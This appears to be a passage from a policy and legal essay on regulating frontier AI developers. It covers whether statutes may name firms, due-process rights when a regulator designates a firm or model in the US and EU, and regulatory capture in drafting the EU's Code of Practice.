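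Williams compared the publishing rule to laws that keep commercial banks out of investment banking. The rule restricted a line of business, it would expire, and until then the companies could still publish through a separate subsidiary. BellSouth's best argument was that Congress had left out GTE, a rival with 18.4 million lines to BellSouth's 24.5 million. Williams answered that GTE's lines were scattered across 27 states, while BellSouth's were concentrated in nine. A concentrated company more often controls both ends of a call, so it has more chances to hide the costs of a new business in its regulated telephone charges. State regulators could also check GTE's costs against those of other local companies, because GTE was the dominant local carrier only in Hawaii.

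Judge David Sentelle, dissenting, argued that if Congress was worried about companies that could abuse a local monopoly, it should have described that power and let courts decide which companies had it. Those might have included GTE or Sprint. By listing names, Congress had skipped the fact-finding, and he could see no motive for that except to punish the Bell companies for their past behaviour. Williams saw no basis in the precedents for treating the use of names as evidence of punishment.

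Williams is more persuasive on punishment, since a temporary duty to use a subsidiary is a mild penalty for decades of alleged abuse. But Sentelle identified a real problem with naming companies in a statute. Williams had to work out from telephone statistics why GTE differed from BellSouth, and the reason would have been clear if the statute had described the dangerous feature. The list did at least cover a definite group, because all twenty companies came out of the same monopoly and no newcomer could join them. Frontier developers have no common origin, and a new one could appear next year.

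### Companies with foreign ties

Congress has since named several companies and institutions linked to foreign governments. In 2017 it barred federal agencies from using the products of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Antivirus software has deep access to the computers it protects, and experts told Congress that Russia could exploit Kaspersky's products with or without the company's cooperation. Kaspersky said Congress should have passed a general law covering any security company that operated in Russia or used Russian networks. Tatel answered that the experts had warned about Kaspersky and not the others, which put it "in a class of its own". The statute also ordered a wider review of how agencies remove suspect products, much as the Nixon statute had set up a commission.

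Tatel's opinion helps the case for regulating AI before a disaster. Nobody had proved that Kaspersky's software had harmed federal systems or ever would. Tatel held that Congress need not "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences", and that it could weigh a modest probability against a very large harm. Most arguments for frontier AI laws rely on the same reasoning. But the burden on Kaspersky was unusually light, because only the government had stopped buying its software and everyone else still could. A law that kept a developer from selling to anyone would be harder to defend.

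In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that identified a pending lawsuit by its docket number. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran were trying to collect from assets of its central bank, Bank Markazi, and Congress passed the statute to make those assets available to them. The Court rejected the bank's assumption that legislation must be generally applicable, noting that courts had upheld laws about a single memorial and a single oil tanker. It also stressed that the case involved foreign affairs, where Congress and the president have the leading role.

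Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He imagined two neighbours in a dispute over a fence, one of whom persuades the legislature to change the rules of evidence for that case alone. The legislature has then chosen the winner that the court announces. *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality* criticises the majority for dismissing the bank's argument too quickly, given how many constitutional clauses support generality. Zoldan (2017) likewise argues that the Constitution's separate bans on attainders, retroactive laws and unequal treatment reflect a common principle that should restrain special legislation. That reading of the text is reasonable, but the Supreme Court does not apply it.

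The most recent test was the 2024 statute on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. One provision named TikTok and ByteDance, and another let the president, after public notice and a report to Congress, designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if they had more than a million monthly users and posed a significant threat to national security. American companies could not distribute or maintain an app covered by either provision unless its owner sold it to someone outside the adversary's control.

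In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the provisions on TikTok and rejected the company's attainder claim under all three tests. It reasoned that a forced sale is not a confiscation because the owner gets paid, and that the ban was not permanent because TikTok could return to the American market at any time by completing a sale. The court also rejected a claim that naming TikTok denied it equal protection. Steilen (2024), a law professor who filed a brief supporting TikTok, had argued from the history of colonial attainders that the statute was an attainder.

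The Supreme Court never decided the attainder question, so the ruling on it has the authority of only one appeals court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Court directed the parties to focus on freedom of speech. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld the statute against the free-speech challenge and emphasised "the inherent narrowness of our holding". It found that the app's scale, its exposure to Chinese control and the personal data of its 170 million American users justified treating it differently. A law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

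These three decisions support an AI statute less than they seem to, because in each the judges deferred to Congress on foreign or security matters and the parties were tied to Russia, Iran or China. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American companies. A government lawyer would certainly invoke national security to defend a law regulating them too, and might succeed, but the Bell cases are the safer guide to how courts treat domestic firms.

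### The German rule against single-case laws

Article 19(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires laws that restrict a basic right to apply generally and not merely to a single case. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this as a ban on arbitrarily selecting one case from a series of similar ones. A law may still cover very few cases if there are no others like them.

The court applied the article to nuclear power in its judgment of 6 December 2016. A 2002 law had given each German reactor a fixed quantity of electricity to produce before closing. In late 2010 parliament raised the quantities, which extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within months of the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, parliament cancelled the extension and set a closing date for each of the country's 17 reactors, which the statute listed by name. Three of the four utilities operating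 the reactors, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, brought constitutional complaints.

The utilities lost on the single-case rule because parliament had listed every reactor still licensed to produce power instead of singling some out. The court also upheld the closing dates and the cancellation of the 2010 extension. It accepted that parliament could reassess the risk after Fukushima even though the accident had revealed nothing new about the safety of German plants. It held that the phase-out was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired anything.

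But the court found that the statute did not adequately compensate the companies for two losses. The fixed dates left Vattenfall and RWE unable to use up substantial parts of their 2002 quantities, a burden their competitors did not share. The statute also provided no compensation for investments that the companies made between October 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the extension. The court ordered parliament to fix both problems by mid-2018. In 2020 it held that parliament's first attempt was inadequate, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the four utilities about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

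A complete list can satisfy the rule against single-case laws and still treat the listed companies unequally, because the same kind of deadline costs some of them more than others. Nuclear power was an easy industry to list because Germany had stopped licensing new commercial reactors. The list could not go out of date, but a list of AI companies could be incomplete within months.

### Three imagined clauses

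There are three ways to write a law that covers only a few firms. The drafter can name them, describe them so narrowly that nobody else could fit, or describe an open class that happens to be small. Suppose that Congress wants certain developers to give federal testers every new model 30 days before release, and considers three versions of the clause:

- **The name clause** covers "Anthropic, Google and OpenAI".
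- **The revenue clause** covers any developer whose revenue from AI models in calendar year 2025 exceeded a certain sum, which the drafters set so that only those three companies qualify.
- **The risk clause** covers any developer whose model, in tests of a published kind, gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

The name clause would probably survive in the United States. It specifies its targets, but it has an obvious safety purpose, and a month of testing is far milder than banishment or exclusion from a profession. The clause would be harder to defend if a company it omits, such as xAI or Meta, had an equally capable model. The government would then have to explain the omission as convincingly as Williams explained GTE's. Congress would strengthen the government's case by holding hearings on the three companies' models, adding an expiry date and creating a general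 procedure to cover other companies. A harsher clause would be much more vulnerable. If Congress barred the same three companies from releasing models for five years and cited their past accidents, it would come close to what New York did to Consolidated Edison.

Under the German rule, leaving out a similar company could be enough to invalidate the clause that names firms, because the list would then pick only some cases from a series of similar ones. The comparison is mostly hypothetical, because Germany's main rules for frontier AI come from the EU's AI Act.

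The revenue clause covers a fixed set of firms, even though its wording is more general, because revenue in 2025 will never change. A company that overtakes all three in 2027 will never be covered, and none of the three can ever leave. The general wording would not avoid the ban on attainders, which protects people whom a law describes as well as those it names. The revenue clause might do worse than the name clause under the functional test, because old sales figures have little to do with what a new model can do, and judges look for another motive when a law's criterion fits its purpose poorly.

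Legislatures do write such clauses. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress barred tankers from Prince William Sound if they had spilled more than a million gallons since a date two days before the accident. This was the single-tanker law that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Bank Markazi*, and an appeals court had upheld it. In 2009, after firms that the government had bailed out paid their employees bonuses, the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder* uses that bill to illustrate the constitutional problem with legislating narrowly.

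Courts are stricter when a law that covers only a few firms affects speech. Williams discussed a Minnesota tax on newsprint and ink that exempted the first $100,000 of a publication's yearly use. Fewer than one in twenty of the state's newspapers paid the tax, and one publisher bore two-thirds of the burden, so the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. Williams also discussed a law in which Congress barred regulators from extending any current temporary waiver of a rule on owning both newspapers and television stations. Only Rupert Murdoch's company held such waivers, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the provision in 1988. According to Williams, the judges had reason to suspect that lawmakers were hostile to what the targets published. A dollar threshold in an AI law would raise the same suspicion if legislators had complained about a particular chatbot's political answers.

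The revenue clause would describe an open class if it referred to revenue in "the preceding calendar year", as California's SB 53 does. This small change would fix much of what is wrong with the clause.

The risk clause is the easiest to defend. It might cover the same three companies on the day it takes effect, but like any capability threshold it is based on the danger itself, and a developer that makes its models safe is no longer covered. It also answers Sentelle's objection, because legislators describe the feature and someone else decides which developers have it. A drafter could still abuse the clause by choosing a test that one company's model is known to fail. One way to check for this is to ask whether the drafters would still want the clause if a different company were the first it covered.

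These rules are unlikely to invalidate the existing frontier statutes. The California, New York and Illinois laws name no firms and cover any developer that later meets their criteria, and duties to publish frameworks, report incidents or undergo audits do not resemble historical punishments. The California and Illinois constitutions also restrict special laws where a general law could apply, but courts usually accept a classification that has a reasonable basis, and the compute threshold has one even though it is a rough proxy.

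### Whether naming is more honest

If a legislature has particular companies in mind, naming them in the statute has some advantages. Voters can see whom the law affects, and legislators have to defend the choice. A court can consider the reasons for that choice without first working out which companies a date or dollar threshold was meant to reach. A named company's circumstances may also get more attention. The D.C. Circuit observed that TikTok had negotiated with the executive branch for a long time and had received individual consideration from Congress, whereas an app designated later might get only a public notice and a report. A list also avoids the risk that a contrived definition will cover a company that nobody meant to regulate.

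One argument against naming firms in a statute is that a name does not explain why a firm is regulated. A reader who sees "OpenAI" in the text cannot tell what the company would have to change to stop being covered. If the statute instead describes the firms it covers, a company can contest the description by showing that it lacks the relevant feature or that a rival has it. Another argument is that naming encourages firms to bargain for individual exemptions. A company on a list only has to persuade legislators to remove its name, while a company that wants to escape a risk threshold has to persuade them to weaken it for everyone.

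Naming firms does seem more honest than the revenue clause, which has all the defects of a list but hides them. It is still worse than an open description because it doesn't state why those firms were chosen. Naming is most defensible in an emergency, when one company poses a documented danger and the legislature has no time to define the class. Congress was in roughly that position with Nixon's tapes. Even then, the statute should state the danger, expire after a fixed period and provide a way to cover any other company that comes to pose the same danger.

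## Notice, hearing and review for a designated firm

When a law describes the firms it regulates instead of naming them, someone must decide whether a particular company or model fits the description. When an official makes that decision, it is a designation, and the company may think the official has the facts wrong. Procedural fairness means notice, a chance to answer, stated reasons, an unbiased decision-maker and independent review. How much of this a company can demand depends partly on whether officials are making a rule or applying one, which is hard to tell when only a few firms are regulated.

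### Two Denver tax cases

American law bases this distinction on two disputes over property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court reviewed the city's charges to landowners for paving Eighth Avenue. The city had told the owners that they could file written objections within 30 days and that the council would hear them. The owners filed eleven objections, one of which was that the charges exceeded what the paving was worth to their lots. The council then met without telling them and approved the charges.

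The Court held that the city could decide to pave the street without holding a hearing. But once a legislature lets a lesser body decide who pays and how much, each taxpayer has a right to a hearing before the charge becomes final. Written objections were not enough, especially as Colorado gave the owners no later chance to object in court. The owners had to be able to support their case "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

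Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), a company complained that state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% without giving it a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that the company had no right to one. He reasoned that when a rule applies to "more than a few people", they cannot all have a direct voice in it, and their protection is their power over those who make the rule. *Londoner* was different because it involved a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

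A rule for five frontier developers affects a group as small as the one in *Londoner*, but it applies to all five on the same ground, as in *Bi-Metallic*. Holmes's practical argument fails here, since a regulator could hear five companies in a day. His political argument is stronger here than it was in *Bi-Metallic*, because the companies, though they cannot vote, have far more influence over legislators than a Denver landowner did.

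Later courts gave more weight to the grounds for a decision than to the number of parties it affected. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co* (1973), the Supreme Court held that railways had no right to an oral hearing before a federal agency set industry-wide charges for the use of freight cars. The Court found it sufficient that the agency had accepted written submissions.

The D.C. Circuit went further in *Hercules Incorporated v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978). The EPA had limited discharges of two pesticides, one of which had only one American manufacturer, the chemical company Velsicol. Velsicol and Hercules argued that the agency was really judging them and owed them a trial-like procedure. The court disagreed because the agency had studied how poisonous the substances were, which raises the same questions "whether the substance is discharged by one manufacturer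 or one thousand". It added that the standards also affected people who fished in the water or drank it, and that they could take part too. The federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs agency decision-making, supports this view because it defines a rule to include statements of "particular applicability".

In 1972 a federal trial judge held that the mining company Anaconda was entitled to a trial-type hearing on an emission standard that applied only to its operations and rested on facts about them, according to ELR's digest of *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1972). An appeals court reversed the ruling the next year because, as in *Hercules*, many others had a right to be heard on how much pollution to allow, according to ELR's summary of the appeal.

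On this reasoning, a regulator makes a rule when it requires every developer above a compute threshold to test for biological risk, even if there are only five such developers. They can comment on the rule like everyone else. If the regulator then finds that one company's model failed the test, it has decided a disputed fact about that company, and the argument for a hearing is much stronger. California mostly avoids the problem because each company decides for itself whether it exceeds the thresholds, and can dispute the point in court if the state sues.

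The distinction also affects who may advise the decision-maker. In *Hercules*, the official who drafted the final decision had consulted EPA scientists in private, and the court upheld the decision on those facts. In a formal adjudication, the Administrative Procedure Act stops staff who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide it. This would be difficult for an AI regulator with a dozen specialists, because the people who tested a model and argued that it was dangerous could help write the next general standard, but the regulator would need someone else to judge the model.

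### Who may sue in Europe

In the EU, a similar distinction determines who may go to court. A company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. To challenge a general measure or a decision addressed to someone else, the company usually has to show that it concerns the company directly and individually.

The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Plaumann imported clementines into Germany. The German government had asked the European Commission for permission to lower the customs duty on them, and the Commission had refused. The Court of Justice held that Plaumann could not challenge the refusal, because the refusal affected the company only as an importer of clementines, a trade anyone could take up. To sue, a company needed attributes peculiar to it, or circumstances that set it apart from everyone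 else as clearly as if the decision had been addressed to it.

A firm does not satisfy this test merely by being one of very few, even if the Commission knows exactly who they are. In principle a newcomer could train a frontier model, just as a newcomer could import clementines, though it would need billions of euros. Legislators who keep the class open make the law more general, but they also make it harder for the regulated firms to challenge. Companies in a closed class, such as those whose revenue exceeded a set threshold in 2025, would have a better claim to individual concern.

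Since 2009 the EU treaties have also let a company challenge a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that legislation does not count as a regulatory act. A frontier developer therefore could not have asked the General Court to annul the AI Act merely because the Act regulates it. It has a better chance against a later Commission measure that changes the compute threshold. It can certainly challenge the designation of its own model, and can argue in that case that the underlying rule is invalid. But groups that represent the public will almost never have standing to object if the Commission decides not to designate a model.

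### Designating a model under the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's *Article 52* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The procedure begins with the developer's two-week notification. According to the corresponding recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, this notification can fall due before training ends.

With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The burden is on the developer, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. That burden is hard to meet during training, because the developer has to make claims about an unfinished model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply.

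The Commission may also, on its own initiative, designate a model that a developer failed to notify, or one below the threshold that meets the Act's other criteria. A warning from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can start this process. The Commission states in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, but developers have little other guidance on the criteria. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document listed further rules on the designation criteria among the Commission's de-prioritised work for the year.

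Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not require a hearing before the Commission designates a model on its own initiative. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights probably fills that gap, because it gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would harm them. But a developer cannot look up how many days it would have to respond or which documents it would see.

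A developer facing a fine has much stronger procedural rights than one facing designation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file if they promise not to share it with the company. Some difference in rights is reasonable because fines are punitive, but designation brings the heavier duties. The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, criticised this power in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) because the draft included no right to be heard.

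A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the broader criteria can request a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. Leading developers may have replaced the model by then. The text provides no equivalent route for a developer whose model passed the compute threshold and whose rebuttal failed, though either developer can go to the General Court.

The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. This would help the rules apply equally, because a developer could check whether a rival's similar model was listed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August. It mentions a list of more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content but no list of designated models.

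### Gatekeepers and ByteDance

The AI Act's drafters borrowed much of this procedure from the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat their users and competitors. It applies to companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets these thresholds:

- **Size:** EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same platform service offered in at least three member states.
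- **Users:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Durability:** user numbers at that level in each of the last three years.

A company has two months to notify the Commission after it meets the thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that, "exceptionally", it is not a gatekeeper despite meeting the thresholds. If its arguments clearly call into question the presumption that it is one, the Commission can open a market investigation, in which the company has at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings.

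These rebuttals sometimes succeed. In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify as gateways even though they met the thresholds, and in 2024 it decided the same about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing. It has also designated Apple's iPadOS, which was below the thresholds. By the end of 2025 it had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

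ByteDance sued in November 2023, arguing that its market value came mainly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta rather than an entrenched power. The General Court rejected the challenge in July 2024, in case T-1077/23. It accepted the company's worldwide value as a sign of its financial strength and its potential to make money from European users. The court found that TikTok might have been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU. It also rejected ByteDance's claim that the Commission had violated its rights of defence, and ByteDance appealed.

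The duties took effect while the case was pending. ByteDance asked for a suspension, but the court's president refused it in February 2024, a month before the company had to comply. An expedited procedure allowed the court to rule eight months after the suit began. A new AI developer would probably argue, as ByteDance did, that it is only a challenger. The ruling suggests that this argument will not help much if the developer has already grown large.

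### How MetLife left the class

The United States gave financial companies stronger rights. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council can designate a nonbank company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

The Council first sends a company written notice of a proposed designation, with an explanation. The company has 30 days to request a hearing. The designation becomes final only if two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, approve it, and the Council must state its reasons. The company then has 30 days to sue in a federal district court. The Council must reconsider each designation every year.

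The Council designated the insurer AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, followed by two more insurers, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded its designation for three reasons. First, the Council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed distress and considered what would follow. An agency may change its policy if it admits and explains the change, but the Council denied having made one. Second, the Council had failed to estimate what other firms would lose if MetLife got into trouble. Third, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had held in 2015, in a case about power plants, that an agency regulating where "appropriate" must consider cost.

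Of these, the demand for an estimate of vulnerability is the most worrying for AI. Large insurers rarely fail, so there is little data for estimating the chance that one will, and AIG looked sound not long before its rescue in 2008. An AI regulator would have even less data if it had to estimate the probability that a particular model would cause a catastrophe. It also could not count on the deference that the judges in the Kaspersky case showed to Congress.

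By October 2018 none of the four designations remained. GE Capital earned its release in June 2016 by selling most of its business, the kind of exit an open class is meant to allow. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, after a new administration had brought in members more sceptical of designation. The government dropped its appeal against MetLife's victory in January 2018.

Only one of the four companies lost its designation by court order, but the ruling made the remaining designations harder to defend. It also led to unequal treatment. Prudential had contested its designation before the Council but had not sued, so it stayed under federal supervision for two and a half years after a court freed its closest competitor.

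### Petitioning Parliament

In the United Kingdom, a company can sometimes get a hearing before a law passes if the bill is hybrid, meaning a public bill that affects particular private interests differently from other interests of the same kind. Officials called examiners check whether a bill is hybrid. If it is, those whom it specially and directly affects can petition against it. A select committee in each House hears the petitioners, who often bring lawyers and witnesses, and can amend the bill. Petitioners may ask for changes that protect them, but they cannot challenge the principle of the bill, which the House has already approved.

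Parliament now uses the procedure mostly for railways. The bill for the first phase of the High Speed 2 line drew nearly 2,000 petitions in the House of Commons and took more than three years to pass.

A closer parallel to AI is the 1976 bill to nationalise Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding companies, which listed the companies it would take over. A backbencher noticed that the list left out a firm that seemed to meet the bill's criteria, and the Speaker ruled that the bill appeared to be hybrid. The government won a motion to bypass the procedure for hybrid bills, with a majority of one. The issue came up again in the House of Lords, and in 1977 the government dropped the ship repairers from the bill rather than go through the hearings.

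An AI bill that named Anthropic and Google but left out OpenAI would have the same defect, though a bill that covered every developer above a suitable threshold probably would not. The procedure therefore gives a hearing to companies that a legislature has singled out from others like them, and *Londoner*'s reasoning is strongest for those companies. But Parliament can set the procedure aside, as the Commons did in 1976, and no court will intervene.

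### What the hearings cost

| Procedure | Notice | Evidence disclosed | Time to answer | Reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | Developer notifies; none specified before the Commission acts on its own initiative | None specified | Rebuttal due with the notification | Required by EU treaty | General Court; some reassessments after six months |
| Digital Markets Act | Company notifies | File access in a market investigation | Rebuttal due with the notification; at least 14 days in an investigation | Required by EU treaty | General Court; Commission review at least every three years |
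| US financial designation | Written notice of the proposal | Explanation of its basis | 30 days to request a hearing | Written, with the final decision | Federal court; yearly reconsideration |
| UK hybrid bill | Published bill and notices | Government's case, heard in committee | Petitioning period of several weeks | Committee reports | Second House; no court |

Delay is the obvious drawback. The Council designated MetLife 17 months after telling the company that it was under consideration, and the lawsuit took more than a year after that. If training methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls nearly thirteenfold in 17 months. At that rate, a model would be obsolete by the time a procedure like the Council's produced a decision about it, however well reasoned. Before *Hercules*, the EPA's first attempt to regulate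 toxic pollutants failed, and a congressman who worked on the law blamed the "formal, cumbersome rulemaking process".

MetLife's and ByteDance's cases differed largely in what the companies could dispute. ByteDance had to overcome a presumption based on its value and user numbers, while MetLife could challenge every step of a forecast about a crisis that had not happened. A compute threshold needs little procedure because it leaves few facts to dispute, whereas a finding that a model has a dangerous capability depends on how someone tested it. A regulator that moves from compute thresholds to capability findings, as ARI recommends, should expect to give developers more time and more of the evidence.

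A designated firm's duties can stay in force while it disputes the designation. If designation initially requires only reporting and testing, a firm that later wins has lost some money and staff time, while the public has had some protection. Keeping the duties in force is harder to defend when they stop a firm from selling its model, because it could lose its market position during a delay of a few months.

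MetLife's victory could also discourage regulators from publishing guidance, because the Council lost partly for departing from the detailed guidance it had published in 2012. A legislature can prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria before it designates any firm under a capability test.

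## Who writes the safety standards

A regulator that must publish its criteria before designating any developer needs someone to write them. Legislatures rarely write them themselves. They require developers to test for severe risks or take adequate precautions, and leave others to decide which risks are severe and which tests would find them. In frontier AI, most of the people able to make those decisions work for the companies that will be bound by them.

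### How dependence becomes capture

An official designing a test of whether a model helps novices make biological weapons needs access to the model without its safeguards, records of its training, and enough experience to know which results are surprising. A nuclear inspector can draw on other plants, university departments and decades of accident reports, but the AI official has about five companies to ask, all of which have a stake in the result.

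Congress has already run into this problem. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, questioned Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. After it replied, Casar (2026) complained that it had withheld the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions. One was how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted computing environment meant to hold it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the logs, but Casar could not assess those reasons without seeing the logs.

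The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries obtain regulation that benefits them by offering politicians votes and money. Even without such a bargain, an official who learns about a risk only from the companies may come to see it as they do. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserving the word for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest. On that definition, a company has not captured its regulator merely because it likes a rule.

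Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied these channels in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), before any American state had a frontier AI law. They reviewed the academic literature on capture and interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These counts don't measure how well each channel worked, and the experts' impressions cannot prove that a company changed a particular rule. Since then, drafts and leaked documents have provided more direct evidence.

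### The arithmetic of a small group

Small groups also find it easier to organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a favourable rule is worth B in total to n equal firms. Each gains B/n whether or not it helped to win the rule, so a firm will pay the lobbying cost c on its own only if B/n exceeds c.

If a rule is worth $500 million to five firms, each firm's share is $100 million, so any one of them would gain from funding a $10 million campaign, even if the other four did nothing. Among 5,000 firms, each share would be $100,000, and no firm would fund the campaign alone. Individual members of the public have even less reason to act. A safety rule worth $3 billion to 340 million Americans is worth less than $9 to each, too little to justify an afternoon spent reading the bill.

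The formula assumes that the firms want the same rule, but frontier developers often don't. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing federal proposals eight days apart that differed on whether the government should be able to block a model. Officials can learn a lot from rivals who criticise each other's plans. The danger is greater where the firms' interests coincide, as they do on replacing several state laws with one federal law.

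A rule can also help large firms by costing small ones proportionally more. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. The large company might support the rule for that reason alone. Exempting smaller firms reverses the effect:

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone complies | Cost if firms at or below $500 million are exempt |
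|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $400 million | 5% | Nothing |

California's SB 53 has an exemption of this kind. In its endorsement of the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. Such a rule adds little work for an incumbent and would burden a newcomer that had not yet built a compliance department, but the heaviest duties do not apply to the newcomer. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company by saying it had not supported SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs.

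The exemption moves the compliance barrier from market entry to the revenue threshold. Suppose a company just below the threshold has revenue of $500 million and a 10% profit margin, so it earns $50 million. If it grows slightly and owes the full $20 million in compliance costs, its profit falls to about $30 million and does not return to $50 million until revenue reaches $700 million. The company has a reason to stop growing, or to sell itself to one that already complies. A legislature could weaken this incentive by phasing in the duties over two or three years. Still, compliance is probably not the main obstacle for a new frontier developer. The $20 million is an invented figure, but it is small compared with a training run that costs over $100 million.

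### Drafting the European Code of Practice

The European Union tried to use the companies' knowledge without letting them write the rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but offers little detail on how. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators introduced the concept of general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left its provisions relatively underspecified. A Code of Practice was meant to supply the detail. The Code is voluntary and creates no new legal obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. But following it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, so the Code's wording mattered nearly as much as a statute's.

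In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the drafting. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report on frontier AI, was a vice-chair of the transparency and copyright group. About 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, authors' groups and campaigners, could comment on the drafts and attend plenary meetings. The companies that make the models also met the chairs in separate workshops.

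The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Early versions included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that they only had to consider. Members of the European Parliament, some of whom had negotiated the Act, protested in a letter in March 2025. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes them as calling it a "dangerous, undemocratic move" to use a code to narrow what the legislators had agreed. The final text, published on 10 July 2025, partly met their objection. It requires developers to consider threats to fundamental rights and to society when they look for systemic risks, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological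 and nuclear weapons.

Campaigners blamed the companies' access. Euronews (2025) reported in April that an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, had concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the code. The investigation drew on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises its finding that civil society groups could often respond only with emojis on an online platform. The European Writers' Council, whose members had taken part, called the procedure flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few American firms had privileged access near the end. They thought a strong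 code would also help the industry, because a clear standard of reasonable care would let insurers cover the risks.

The companies complained as well. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the US government's mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. Meta later refused to sign it, though most other leading developers did. When the final text appeared, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. This description made sense as a way to attract signatures, but it was poorly suited to reassuring anyone who suspected that the industry had captured the drafting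 process.

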